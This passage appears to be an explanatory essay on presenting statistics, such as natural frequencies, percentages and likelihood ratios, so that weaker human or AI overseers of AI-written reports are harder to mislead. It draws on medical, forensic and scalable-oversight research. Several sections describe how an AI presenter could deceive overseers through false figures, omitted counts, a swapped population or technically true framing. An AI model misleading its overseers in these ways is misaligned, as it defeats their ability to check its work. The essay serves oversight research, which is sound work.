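# How to present quantitative evidence so that less capable overseers are harder to mislead

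## How can the same true numbers inform one reader and mislead another?

People who make decisions from statistics rarely see the raw data. They see a percentage, a count, a ratio or a chart that someone else has prepared, and they can draw quite different conclusions from the same facts depending on which of these they get. Psychologists have studied this effect for about thirty years, mostly with medical tests and court evidence. AI has added a setting in which a machine counts and writes up the results for a person, or a weaker AI model, that knows less about the matter than the machine does. Here, "overseer" means that reader, and "presenter" means the system that chooses how to show the evidence.

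Software development already works partly in this way. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They argue that the volume threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the code becomes too hard for experts to follow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that an automated reviewer built on the company's Claude models now reads proposed changes before they are merged. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a similar reviewer at OpenAI and call over-reliance on it a serious risk, because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. Engineers who work this way mostly cannot redo the work and have to judge it from a report.

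Scalable oversight refers to methods for a weaker overseer to supervise a more capable AI system; *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it similarly. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a frontier lab uses such a protocol in production. Part of the difficulty is that human evaluators may form wrong beliefs about what an AI system did, which makes their feedback unreliable (Lang and Forré, 2025, *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*).

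Much of the experimental work compares two protocols. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. In consultancy, one system argues for a single answer, which in the standard set-up is right half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, found that human judges were more accurate with debate (84%) than with consultancy (74%). *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found no such benefit for weaker AI judges. Consultancy is closer to everyday use, because a person who must accept or reject one model's answer is in the same position as the judge, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. In experiments summarised in *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agreed more readily with stronger consultants and so answered less accurately.

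### One code check, worked three ways

Suppose an AI system has written 1,000 code changes, of which 10 are faulty. An automated check flags 8 of the 10 faulty changes and 95 of the 990 sound ones. The system tells its overseer that the check flagged one of the changes. How likely is that change to be faulty?

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 95 | 103 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 895 | 897 |
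| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The counts come from *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, by the psychologists Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), which applied them to a disease and a symptom. The check here is imaginary, and a real one can do much better. OpenAI tuned its code reviewer to raise fewer false alarms, accepting that it would miss some bugs, and Trębacz and colleagues report that authors change their code after 52.7% of its comments.

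The base rate is the share of all changes that are faulty, 10 in 1,000 or 1%. The true positive rate is the share of faulty changes that the check flags, 8 in 10 or 80%, and the false positive rate is the share of sound changes that it flags, 95 in 990 or about 9.6%. The overseer instead needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged changes that are faulty. It is 8 in 103, or 7.8%, so the flagged change is probably sound.

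Textbooks reach this figure through Bayes' rule, a formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D. The vertical bar means "given":

P(H|D) = P(H) × P(D|H) / [P(H) × P(D|H) + P(not H) × P(D|not H)]

An overseer who gets the report in percentages has 1%, 80% and 9.6% to work with, and must compute

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 = 0.078.

That takes five operations, nearly all on decimals: a subtraction to get the 0.99, two multiplications, an addition and a division. A reader who skips them and answers 80% is wrong by a factor of ten. Physicians have made roughly the same mistake with the medical version.

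Natural frequencies are counts from one population, broken down without rescaling. In this form, 10 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and the check flags 8 of those 10 and 95 of the other 990. The share of flagged changes that are faulty is then 8 / (8 + 95), which takes one addition and one division. The overseer can ignore the base rate because the counts already include it; the 95 is large because so many of the changes are sound. If the report also gives the total of 103 flagged changes, the overseer only has to divide.

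Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015) insist in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* that a lone "1 of 10" is not a natural frequency, because the number has meaning only in relation to the other counts from the same sample. Rescaled counts are not natural frequencies either, since writing the same rates as "800 of every 1,000 faulty changes" and "96 of every 1,000 sound changes" only gives the reader percentages in another form. Ayal and Beyth-Marom (2014), in *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, describe an earlier experiment by Lewis and Keren in which 30% of participants answered correctly from unscaled counts and 4% from rescaled ones.

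The remaining route goes through odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule then becomes a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The check flags 8 of 10 faulty changes and 95 of 990 sound ones, so the likelihood ratio for a flag is 8/10 divided by 95/990, or about 8.34. Before the check, the odds that a change is faulty are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by 8.34, making them 8.34 to 99, or about 8 to 95, which is again a probability of 7.8%.

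How much work the odds form saves depends on what the presenter has already calculated. A reader who starts from the three percentages needs six operations: two to turn the base rate into odds, one to find the likelihood ratio, one to multiply them, and two to convert the result back to a probability. A reader who is given the starting odds and the ratio, and who accepts an answer in odds, needs only one. The odds form also makes it easy to add evidence. A second flag, from a check with the same rates and errors independent of the first check's, would multiply the odds by 8.34 again and raise the probability to 41%. But the ratio doesn't include the base rate, so an overseer who reads "a flag is 8.3 times more likely if the change is faulty" as odds of 8.3 to 1 will wrongly conclude that the change has an 89% chance of being faulty.

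These errors change which review comments seem worth checking. Trębacz and colleagues value a comment as the chance that it is correct times the cost it saves, minus the cost of human checking, minus the chance that it is wrong times the cost of a false alarm. If we set the cost of a false alarm to zero for simplicity, a comment with a 7.8% chance of being correct is worth checking only if the fault would cost at least about 13 times as much as the check. An overseer who believes the chance is 80% will think 1.25 times is enough.

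The presenter also chooses whether to state a probability as the chance of success (a gain frame) or the chance of failure (a loss frame). "92% of flagged changes are sound" and "8% of flagged changes are faulty" report the same fact. An overseer who reads only the first might approve a flagged change, although it is nearly eight times as likely to be faulty as the average change and about 35 times as likely as an unflagged one.

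### Equal information, unequal effort

A distinction from cognitive science helps explain how these versions differ. In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) asked why people solve some problems more easily from a diagram than from sentences. They call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader could infer everything in each from the other. The two are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy from one is also quick and easy from the other. *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?* (2024) traces the idea to a dispute in the 1970s over whether the mind holds image-like representations.

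On this account, how easy a display is to read depends on the reader's procedures for searching the page, recognising what is relevant and drawing inferences from it, as well as on the display itself. A table of coordinates and a graph can contain the same points, but a reader can spot the maximum at once only on the graph. Spoken Serbian and Croatian are almost identical, but Larkin and Simon write that each side reads the other's newspapers with great difficulty because the alphabets differ. A chess expert sees an open file where a novice sees some empty squares. Physics students who have never learned to reason from diagrams get very little out of them.

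Gigerenzer and Hoffrage applied the argument to probability, using the difficulty of long division in Roman numerals as an illustration. With natural frequencies, Hoffrage and colleagues wrote, "The representation does part of the computation." The 8 and the 95 are the two rates already weighted by the numbers of faulty and sound changes.

The percentages and the counts do not carry quite the same information. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage point out that absolute counts also convey the sample size. An 80% true positive rate could rest on ten faulty changes or on ten thousand. Ten is weak evidence, since a standard 95% confidence interval (Wilson's) for 8 out of 10 runs from about 49% to 94%. If a presenter converts the count into a percentage, the overseer can no longer see how small the sample was.

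The extra effort is hardest for readers who lack skill or time. Ayal and Beyth-Marom gave 234 students a breast-cancer version of nearly the same table. They always used natural frequencies but varied which cells they filled in, so that the solution took one, two, three or four steps. Every version gave enough information to solve the problem. When the question asked for a count, 55% answered correctly with one step, 21% with two and 10% with four. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came with the first additional step, even in a good format.

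In a second study, 130 MBA students read percentages, and then some had to answer with a percentage and others with a count. Among the less numerate students, correct answers fell from 61.3% to 34.5% when the question asked for a count. Among the more numerate, they fell from 77.4% to 64.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. This difference between the groups is at most suggestive, because it appeared when the researchers split the sample at the median numeracy score but not when they used the full numeracy scale. In a further experiment, participants took an average of 95 seconds when the data and the question used different formats and 71 seconds when the formats matched.

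Skill can make up for a poor format. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) cites a meta-analytic estimate that about 4% of answers are correct when problems use conditional probabilities and 24% when they use natural frequencies. It also finds that training improves performance in both formats and that mathematically trained people can do well with probabilities. The same three percentages can therefore inform an engineer who knows Bayes' rule and has a few minutes to apply it, but mislead a colleague who lacks both the knowledge and the time.

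The participants in these experiments were people, and nobody was trying to fool them, so we can only infer that overseers would lose as much accuracy, or more, when an AI system picks the format. The inference is weaker for AI overseers, because a language model does not have a student's procedures and may have little difficulty multiplying decimals.

### False figures, selected figures and chosen formats

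A presenter can mislead by giving false numbers. It could report that the check flags 9 sound changes when it flags 95, which raises the apparent predictive value to 8 in 17, or 47%. It can also report only some of the true figures, such as the 8 in 10 without the 95. Or it can report every relevant figure accurately, but in a format from which this particular overseer will probably draw the wrong conclusion, such as the three percentages for someone with no time to combine them.

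*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides deception by language models into fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", which means technically true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implication. This last category covers somewhat more than format. All 50 benchmarks surveyed in the paper test fabrication, and nine test omission. Three touch on pragmatic distortion, but none makes it the main focus. Simple fact-checking can't catch pragmatic distortion, because there is no false statement to find.

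Shi and colleagues count any output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs as deception, whether or not the system pursues a goal in doing so. This includes number formats that mislead readers without any plan to do so. Michael and colleagues note that when human raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training on their ratings teaches a model to sound truthful. Ordinary training on such ratings could also favour whatever number formats raters find convincing, though this is conjecture.

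Format is the main subject from here on, but no format can make up for omitted numbers. If the report leaves out the 95 false alarms, rewriting it in natural frequencies does not help. An overseer who knows only that 10 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and that the check flags 8 of those, cannot work out the predictive value. It could be anywhere from 0.8%, if the check also flags every sound change, to 100%, if it flags none of them.

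The choice of population is a less visible kind of selection. For example, a hastier project might have 100 faulty changes out of 1,000. With the same true and false positive rates as before, the check flags 80 faulty changes and about 86 sound ones, so its predictive value is now 48%. Every count is true and presented in the recommended format, but an overseer who applies the 48% to a change from the ordinary codebase overstates the risk sixfold. Some choices involve both selection and format, such as giving a percentage without its denominator.

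Michael and colleagues' consultancy experiments show how much a reader can be misled by the selection of evidence. The judges had not read the story and saw only short quotations from it, which the consultant chose and the software verified as exact. The software did not check the consultant's own argument. With human consultants, 52% of the judges' errors came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

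### Understanding an honest presenter, resisting a dishonest one

A format can help overseers understand an honest presenter or prevent a dishonest one from misleading them, and achieving the first goal does not guarantee the second. Zhang and colleagues separate these goals in a mathematical model of a person who questions an AI system about a claim and accepts it only after enough checks have passed. One error rate is the probability that the person accepts a false claim, whatever strategy the system uses. The other is the probability that the person fails to accept a true claim from an honest system, which can happen because the system answers a fair question badly or because the person makes a mistake in a check.

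Each extra check makes an overseer less likely to accept a false claim but also more likely to reject a true one. Suppose the checks are independent, and a false claim passes each one 50% of the time while an honestly defended true claim passes 95% of the time. After five checks, the false claim has a 3% chance of being accepted and the true claim has a 77% chance. At the extreme, an overseer who ignores all reported numbers can't be misled by them, but also learns nothing from them.

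Formats can involve the same trade-off. From an honest presenter, "8 of the 103 flagged changes are faulty" is hard to improve on, since it leaves the overseer almost nothing to compute. But it includes no base rate, so if a dishonest presenter offers "80 of 166" from the hastier project, nothing in the report reveals the switch. A report that lists all the counts, including 100 faulty changes in 1,000, at least lets the overseer compare them with what they know about the codebase from elsewhere. It also adds a step, and Ayal and Beyth-Marom's students show how much one step can reduce accuracy.

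Experiments on number formats have mostly measured how often people understand figures presented by an honest experimenter. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a consultant is instructed to persuade the judge that its assigned statement is correct, whether or not it is. A format's high score with an honest presenter doesn't show how well it would work when such a consultant uses it.

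## How much do natural frequencies help physicians and others read test results?

In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Grayboys asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School this question: if a disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%, what is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease? The question leaves out the true positive rate, but if it is close to 100%, the answer is about 2%, because roughly 50 healthy people test positive for every sick person who does. Only 11 of the 60 said 2%, as Hoffrage and Gigerenzer recount in *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts* (2004). The most common answer was 95%, which 27 of them gave.

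Four years later, David Eddy reported a similar result for mammograms. He gave physicians a base rate of 1%, a true positive rate of 79% and a false positive rate of 9.6%. The chance of cancer after a positive result is then 7.7%, but 95 out of 100 physicians put it between 70% and 80%. Eddy's study was informal, and he did not specify who the physicians were. In a later, better-documented survey, Gigerenzer asked 160 gynaecologists a version of the problem at the start of a training session (*What are natural frequencies?*, 2011). The correct answer was about 9%, but 60% said 80% to 90% and another 19% said 1%, so 79% were badly wrong. He and four colleagues had published these figures in *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (2007), where they blamed such errors on opaque ways of presenting statistics.

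Two mistakes account for most of these answers. One is treating the true positive rate as the predictive value. The other is ignoring the base rate, as the Harvard doctors did if they reached 95% by subtracting the false positive rate from 100%. An answer of 80% to the mammogram question reflects both mistakes. The gynaecologists who said 1% made the opposite mistake by repeating the base rate as if a positive result carried no information. The errors are regular enough to model. Fenwick and colleagues describe work in which Bayes' rule and five incorrect shortcuts accounted for about 64% of answers to problems stated in probabilities.

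People who misread a test also misinform others about it, even when they have no wish to deceive. In the 1990s a researcher visited 20 German public health centres as a client at low risk of HIV and asked the counsellors what a positive test would mean. None of them used natural frequencies, and 15 said it would be 99.9% or 100% certain that he had the virus. At the rates Hoffrage and Gigerenzer give, the chance was about 50%, because among 10,000 such men one would be infected and test positive, and one uninfected man would also test positive.

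### Counts in place of percentages

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) tested whether changing the format alone would help. Sixty students in Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem, worked on 15 problems on topics such as cancer tests, drunk drivers and school admissions. Each student saw every problem in two of four versions. Two versions gave the base rate and the two test rates, one as percentages and the other as natural frequencies. Students solved 16% of the problems with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. The other two versions gave only the quantities needed for the last step, such as how many women test positive and how many both test positive and have cancer. With these, students solved 28% of the problems with percentages and 50% with natural frequencies.

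An answer counted as correct only if it was right to within rounding and the student's notes showed a valid method. Students did worst with the standard percentages on all 15 problems. In a second experiment, with 15 students who each answered 72 questions, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replaced "the probability is 1%" with "1% of women", which refers to groups of people but keeps the same numbers. Students did about equally well with both wordings, answering 60 of 540 questions correctly with the new one and 66 of 540 with probabilities.

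The same two psychologists later reported the best-known test with practising doctors in *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (1998). An interviewer visited 51 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf, but three would not or could not give numbers. The other 48, who had practised for 14 years on average, each solved two problems in percentages and two in natural frequencies. The researchers varied which problems came in which format.

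| Problem | Correct with percentages | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer | 1 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Breast cancer | 2 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| The other two together | 7 of 48 | 17 of 48 |
| All four | 10 of 96 (10%) | 44 of 96 (46%) |

Later papers quote this study in two ways, which can look like two different results. The overall figures are 10% and 46%. Hoffrage and colleagues open their 2015 article with a larger contrast, 1 of 24 versus 16 of 24, which comes from the colorectal problem alone, where the format made the most difference. On the two problems that did not involve cancer, the physicians improved from about 15% to 35%.

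Hoffrage and Gigerenzer describe one typical participant, a 59-year-old clinic director. Given percentages, he added the true and false positive rates together and told the interviewer that a woman with a positive mammogram had a 90% chance of cancer. He then solved both natural-frequency problems and called the first "so easy."

Natural frequencies also changed the errors physicians made. When physicians reasoned incorrectly, their estimates were off by an average of 51 percentage points with percentages and 29 with natural frequencies. With percentages, 38 of the 96 answers repeated the true positive rate or subtracted the false positive rate from it. With natural frequencies, only 10 did so, but 24 used only one total, either the number of sick people or the number of positive results, which usually gives too low an estimate. If code reviewers erred in the same way, percentages would lead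 them to overrate a flag, and natural frequencies would more often lead them to underrate it.

In a companion study with 96 medical students and interns, natural frequencies raised correct answers from 18% to 57%. With the standard percentages, participants who had heard of Bayes' rule solved 19% of problems, about the same as the 17% solved by those who had not. Some who had heard of the rule wrote that it would give the answer but that they had forgotten it.

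### Why most readers still fail

Later experiments have mostly found lower success rates. The estimates given earlier, 4% correct with conditional probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, come from the psychologists Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs, who pooled two decades of experiments in a 2017 meta-analysis. Readers are thus six times as likely to answer correctly with natural frequencies, but about three in four still get the answer wrong.

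An earlier version of the analysis, *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), covered 90 effects from 30 papers. It found that natural frequencies helped less when both the frequency and percentage versions came with a picture, and when both gave only the quantities needed for the last step. In either case, readers given percentages had another kind of help. Natural frequencies also helped less when the frequency versions asked for the answer in the same format as the data. This is harder to explain, because Ayal and Beyth-Marom had found that matching formats make such problems easier.

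Results also depend on the population and the problem. In *Overcoming Difficulties in Bayesian Reasoning*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) compared their Salzburg students with a group tested by Mellers and McGraw, whose overall success rate was less than half as high. Practice could not explain the difference, since the Salzburg students did slightly better on their first problem than on the other 29. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage thought mathematics teaching was a likelier cause. Natural frequencies hardly helped either group with a problem about the colour of a taxi in an accident, and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage could not explain why.

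Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, studied why most people fail to solve these problems even when given natural frequencies. Many of their participants converted the frequencies back into probabilities, which made the calculation harder. Weber and colleagues attribute this to the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar method keeps people from seeing an easier one. A report that uses natural frequencies can therefore still fail if the overseer is in the habit of thinking in percentages.

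Skill with numbers also limits how much natural frequencies help. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave 346 American college students an 11-question numeracy test and two problems, one about a prenatal test and one about drunk driving. Each student saw one problem in natural frequencies and the other in probabilities. With natural frequencies, 27% of the more numerate half solved one problem and 31% solved the other, compared with 7% and 10% of the less numerate half. With probabilities, no more than 7% of any group solved either problem. More numerate students also benefited more when Chapman and Liu used the full numeracy scale, although gains are hard to compare when almost no one solves the problems with probabilities. A common wrong answer to the driving problem in natural frequencies was "55 out of 10,000", which has the right number of drunk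 drivers in accidents but divides it by all car trips instead of by the trips with drunk drivers.

An earlier British experiment by Bramwell and colleagues fits this pattern, since natural frequencies helped obstetricians interpret a prenatal test but did not help midwives, pregnant women or the women's companions. In contrast, six of Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's physicians told the interviewer that they could not deal with numbers, yet with natural frequencies they reasoned correctly as often as their colleagues. But six is a small number, and doctors who say they are bad with numbers may still score higher than many students on a numeracy test.

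### What counts as a natural frequency

Part of the disagreement in this literature is over what counts as a natural frequency. In 2011 a review from Cochrane, a network that summarises medical evidence, concluded that people understood natural frequencies better than probabilities. The same year, an article in *Annals of Internal Medicine* concluded that natural frequencies were not the best way to convey the benefits and harms of treatment. Gigerenzer replied that the *Annals* trial had compared percentages, such as 2% of people on a drug having diarrhoea, with single counts, such as 20 in every 1,000, and so had not tested natural frequencies.

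In the original sense, a natural frequency counts cases in which two things are both true, such as women who have breast cancer and test positive, so it already includes the base rate. A single risk has no base rate to include, so writing "20 in 1,000" instead of "2%" saves the reader no calculation. It may be clearer or less clear for other reasons, but the experiments on predictive values don't show which.

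Real counts can also mislead if they come from a sample in which someone chose how many cases of each kind to include. In their 1999 article, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage exclude studies that use such samples. Suppose a developer tested the code check from the earlier example on 1,000 faulty and 1,000 sound changes. At the same rates, it would flag 800 of the faulty changes and 96 of the sound ones, so 89% of the flagged changes (800 of 896) would be faulty. In the codebase, where only 1% of changes are faulty, the share of flagged changes that are faulty is still 7.8%.

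Hoffrage and colleagues list several medical bodies that recommend natural frequencies, including Cochrane and Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. A similar rule for AI systems would achieve little if a system could comply by writing "the check flags 80 in 100 faulty changes". The rule would have to specify which counts to report and require that they come from the population the overseer is deciding about.

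### Why the format helps

Researchers broadly agree that natural frequencies help, but they have argued for more than twenty years about why. In *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer present the two main explanations as claims about how people process the numbers.

According to the ecological rationality account, people reason best with information in the form they have always encountered. For most of history, they learned about risks one case at a time, and natural frequencies are tallies of those cases. Percentages came into common use only in the nineteenth century. If the account is right, counts that preserve the base rate should have an advantage that other formats lack, and readers should need little analytic skill to benefit. Gigerenzer points out that even ten-year-olds can work out a predictive value from natural frequencies.

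According to the nested sets account, natural frequencies help because they show which group lies inside which. For example, the 8 faulty changes that were flagged are among the 10 faulty changes, which are among the 1,000 changes. If this account is right, any wording or diagram that makes the groups equally clear should work as well, even with percentages. People with stronger analytic ability should also gain more, because people still have to reason about the groups.

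The Salzburg results give some support to the first account. Even though the short versions gave students the overlap between groups directly, 28% of answers were correct with percentages and 50% with counts. Among the German medical students, the figures were 50% and 68%. These students also got 57% right with the longer natural-frequency version, so sparing them some arithmetic helped almost as much as giving them counts. Chapman and Liu argue that their results count against an evolutionary explanation, since evolution shapes a species as a whole and the benefit went mainly to numerate people. Gary Brase, who defends the ecological account, replies that numerate people are better at turning a written problem into a form that suits the mind, which makes the two accounts hard to tell apart.

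Changes unrelated to counts can also help. In experiments that Fenwick and colleagues review, clearer wording alone raised correct answers from about 5% to over 40%. In one study, telling readers why false positives happen, for instance because harmless cysts can show up on a mammogram, raised correct answers from 16% to 42%, although later work found that such explanations did not reliably lead to correct answers. The nested sets account easily explains the effect of clearer wording, but neither account does much to explain the effect of telling readers why false positives happen.

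Fenwick and colleagues propose that natural frequencies and clear groupings help novices by making some methods easier to use. They suggest that experienced people have other methods, such as Bayes' rule, odds or a tree they can picture without drawing it, which become automatic with practice. This would explain why a minority solve problems in percentages without help. It also fits a study in which advanced medical students read diagrams with every number filled in, and solved 70% to 73% of the problems with probabilities and 80% of those with natural frequencies. But the proposal is more a research programme than a tested theory, and its most direct evidence, on mathematically trained experts, comes from a study that Fenwick and colleagues have not yet published.

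These views imply different ways to train an overseer. If the ecological account is right, the overseer should learn to convert everything into counts. If the nested sets account is right, the overseer should learn to ask which group a number describes, and percentages are acceptable once that is clear. Fenwick and colleagues' view suggests that an engineer who judges flagged changes every day could learn several methods and depend much less on the format. A presenter would then find it harder to mislead the engineer by choosing the format, though none of these researchers tested that.

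### One test or two

Odds and likelihood ratios are the obvious second method to teach because they make it easy to add evidence. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) compared them with natural frequencies in a preregistered trial of 167 fifth-year medical students in Berlin and 162 psychology students in Konstanz. Each student worked with both formats, in random order, on a test for an unnamed virus with the same numbers as the code check.

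In the natural-frequency version, students read that 8 of 10 infected people and 95 of 990 uninfected people test positive, and answered in the form "__ out of __". In the other version, they read that the odds of infection were 10 to 990 and that a positive result increases the chance of infection eightfold. They answered in odds, and the correct answer was 80 to 990. They then had to say how likely infection was after two positive results.

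For one test, 36.2% of students answered correctly with natural frequencies and 21.6% with likelihood ratios. For two tests, few students answered correctly in either format, but likelihood ratios did better, with 35 of 329 correct (10.6%) compared with 16 of 329 (4.9%) for natural frequencies.

The arithmetic explains the reversal. With natural frequencies, a reader given a second test result must turn 8 of 10 and 95 of 990 back into rates, then apply them to the 8 infected and 95 uninfected people who tested positive the first time. That leaves about 6 infected and 9 uninfected people, or 6 out of 15. With odds, the reader multiplies by the likelihood ratio of eight again and gets 640 to 990. Of the 119 students who solved the one-test problem with natural frequencies, 12 went on to solve the two-test problem, compared with 29 of 71 with likelihood ratios.

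For one test, though, students did worse with the odds version than with natural frequencies. Arithmetic does not explain this, since the odds version needed only an easy multiplication and the natural-frequency version an easy addition. Many students did not seem to understand what odds are. Of the 126 wrong answers, 43 had the correct 80 but the wrong second number, as in "80 to 920", which treats the two numbers as parts of 1,000. Familiarity probably also mattered. Students who had met such problems before did particularly well with natural frequencies, and among them the advantage of likelihood ratios for two tests disappeared. The advantage of natural frequencies for one test was clear only among the medical students. About 10% of all students solved the one-test problem only in the likelihood-ratio version, which is Schulz and colleagues' main reason for teaching both.

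The students also rated the same test as more accurate when the information used likelihood ratios instead of natural frequencies, even though they found likelihood ratios harder to understand. On a scale from −50 to 50, the median accuracy rating was 8 with likelihood ratios and −12 with natural frequencies, while the median ratings for ease of understanding were −15 and 19. This comparison was exploratory, but it is one of the few results here that bear directly on presenters who gain from making evidence look strong.

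Earlier work seems to contradict the result for two tests. Hoffrage and colleagues found that natural frequencies helped medical students with harder problems, including ones with two or three tests, and raised correct answers by 37 percentage points on average. The results differ because, as Schulz and colleagues note, the earlier experiments gave readers the counts of people who had tested positive on both tests, so readers only had to pick the right ones. A presenter who has run two checks on the same code changes can also supply such counts. They reflect any tendency of the two checks to make the same mistakes, whereas multiplying one likelihood ratio by another assumes that there is no such tendency. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that repeated medical tests on one person rarely meet that condition.

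Schulz and colleagues also recommend likelihood ratios, which they say do not depend on context, so a reader can apply them to a new base rate. In 1999, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage objected to a similar claim by Lewis and Keren because the true positive rate can change with the base rate. For example, breast cancer is less common in younger women, and mammograms also detect a smaller share of their cancers. A likelihood ratio measured for a code check in one project may likewise be wrong for another.

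### What training adds

Among Gigerenzer's gynaecologists, 21% gave the right answer at first, and 87% could work it out at the end of a training session in which they learned to translate rates into counts. There was no untrained group for comparison, so the increase reflects the combined effect of teaching and format. The figures are still often cited as evidence for natural frequencies, and Hoffrage and colleagues present them as the results for probabilities and for natural frequencies.

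Controlled studies suggest that teaching people to translate probabilities into natural frequencies has a lasting effect. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer compared a computer tutorial on building natural-frequency trees and grids with one on Bayes' rule. Right after training, about 60% of answers were correct in the rule group and 75% to 90% in the frequency group. Five weeks later, the rule group had dropped to around 20%, while the frequency group had not declined. When participants were rewarded for good performance, however, the rule group stayed at about 70%, and some of its members said they had gone back and practised. An overseer who uses the rule at work would get that practice anyway.

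Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage tried both methods in a one-hour class for medical students. Two months later, 47% of those who had learned to translate probabilities into natural frequencies solved a problem correctly, compared with 16% of those who had learned Bayes' rule. The problem gave probabilities, so the students had to do the conversion themselves. An overseer who receives percentages from an AI system must do the same, but may not be able to assume, as the students could, that the numbers are complete and were not chosen to mislead.

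More recent trials have found less difference between teaching methods. Sirota and colleagues taught some students with frequency wording and others with wording about chances. The two groups improved equally, to between 64% and 74% correct, and still reached about 55% a week later. Both had used diagrams of the same groupings, so the researchers credited the groupings rather than the counts. Kim and colleagues taught South Korean medical students either natural-frequency trees or the formula, and both groups reached about 86%. Students new to the subject gained more from the trees, while those who already knew the formula often did as well or better with it. Even short lessons can help. In a study by Talboy and Schneider, 70% to 72% of participants solved at least one natural-frequency problem after a tutorial of less than ten minutes, compared with just under 55% of an untrained group.

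Training can carry over to harder problems. After a brief lesson on a single test with two outcomes, participants in a study by Hoffrage and colleagues solved 81% of problems with two tests and 40% of problems in which one test had three possible results. In a trial with 515 law and medical students, Steib and colleagues compared four computer-based courses with a control group. All four courses worked, but the students who had previously done well in mathematics gained the most.

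## How do jurors weigh match statistics and likelihood ratios?

Jurors are in a position closer than physicians' to that of an overseer judging an AI system's report. They can't repeat the laboratory work, and they get their statistics from expert witnesses called by a side that wants to win, whereas physicians usually get theirs from people with no stake in the diagnosis. The likeness is only partial in most experiments with mock jurors, because the researchers wrote the testimony, kept its figures accurate and did not let the witness choose the most persuasive wording.

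In real trials, lawyers choose between true statements of the same match statistic. Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, describe cases in which the defendant and the perpetrator shared a blood type found in 1% of people. Prosecution experts often said only that there was one chance in 100 that the defendant would have this blood type if he were innocent. Defence lawyers then made the expert admit that about 10,000 people in a city of a million would have it.

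### Three ways to report a match

A random match probability is the chance that a randomly chosen person or item would match the trace. For example, an expert might say that "one person in 100 has a DNA profile consistent with this one". The expert could instead give a likelihood ratio and say that the results are 100 times more likely if the DNA came from the defendant than if it came from a random person. These two statements are equivalent if the true source is certain to match, because the likelihood ratio is then 1 divided by the random match probability.

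That condition holds for a good DNA sample from one person. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) explains that it fails for most other forensic evidence. For example, two recordings of the same speaker differ, so an expert also has to ask how probable the observed similarity is when the speaker is the same. The condition also fails for the code check in the earlier example. The check misses a fifth of the faulty changes, so its likelihood ratio is 8.3, not the 10.4 you would get from the false positive rate alone.

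The third format puts the likelihood ratio into words. Forensic organisations publish verbal scales for this purpose, and a European guideline uses these terms:

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Weak |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Very strong |
| Over 1 million | Extremely strong |

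The cut-offs are arbitrary, and other scales put them elsewhere. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* gives two examples. Lee and Wagenmakers apply "very strong evidence" to a closely related measure when it is only 30 to 100. Britain's forensic regulator uses "much more probable" for likelihood ratios of 100 to 1,000, while the European guideline uses it for 1,000 to 10,000. The same article found that likelihood ratios for facial comparison were modest compared with the words published scales would attach to them, and that organisations had adopted these scales without published studies validating the terms. One safeguard is to give the number before the words. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* advises this, and adds that anyone who understands the number doesn't need the words.

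### One match in a country of 300 million

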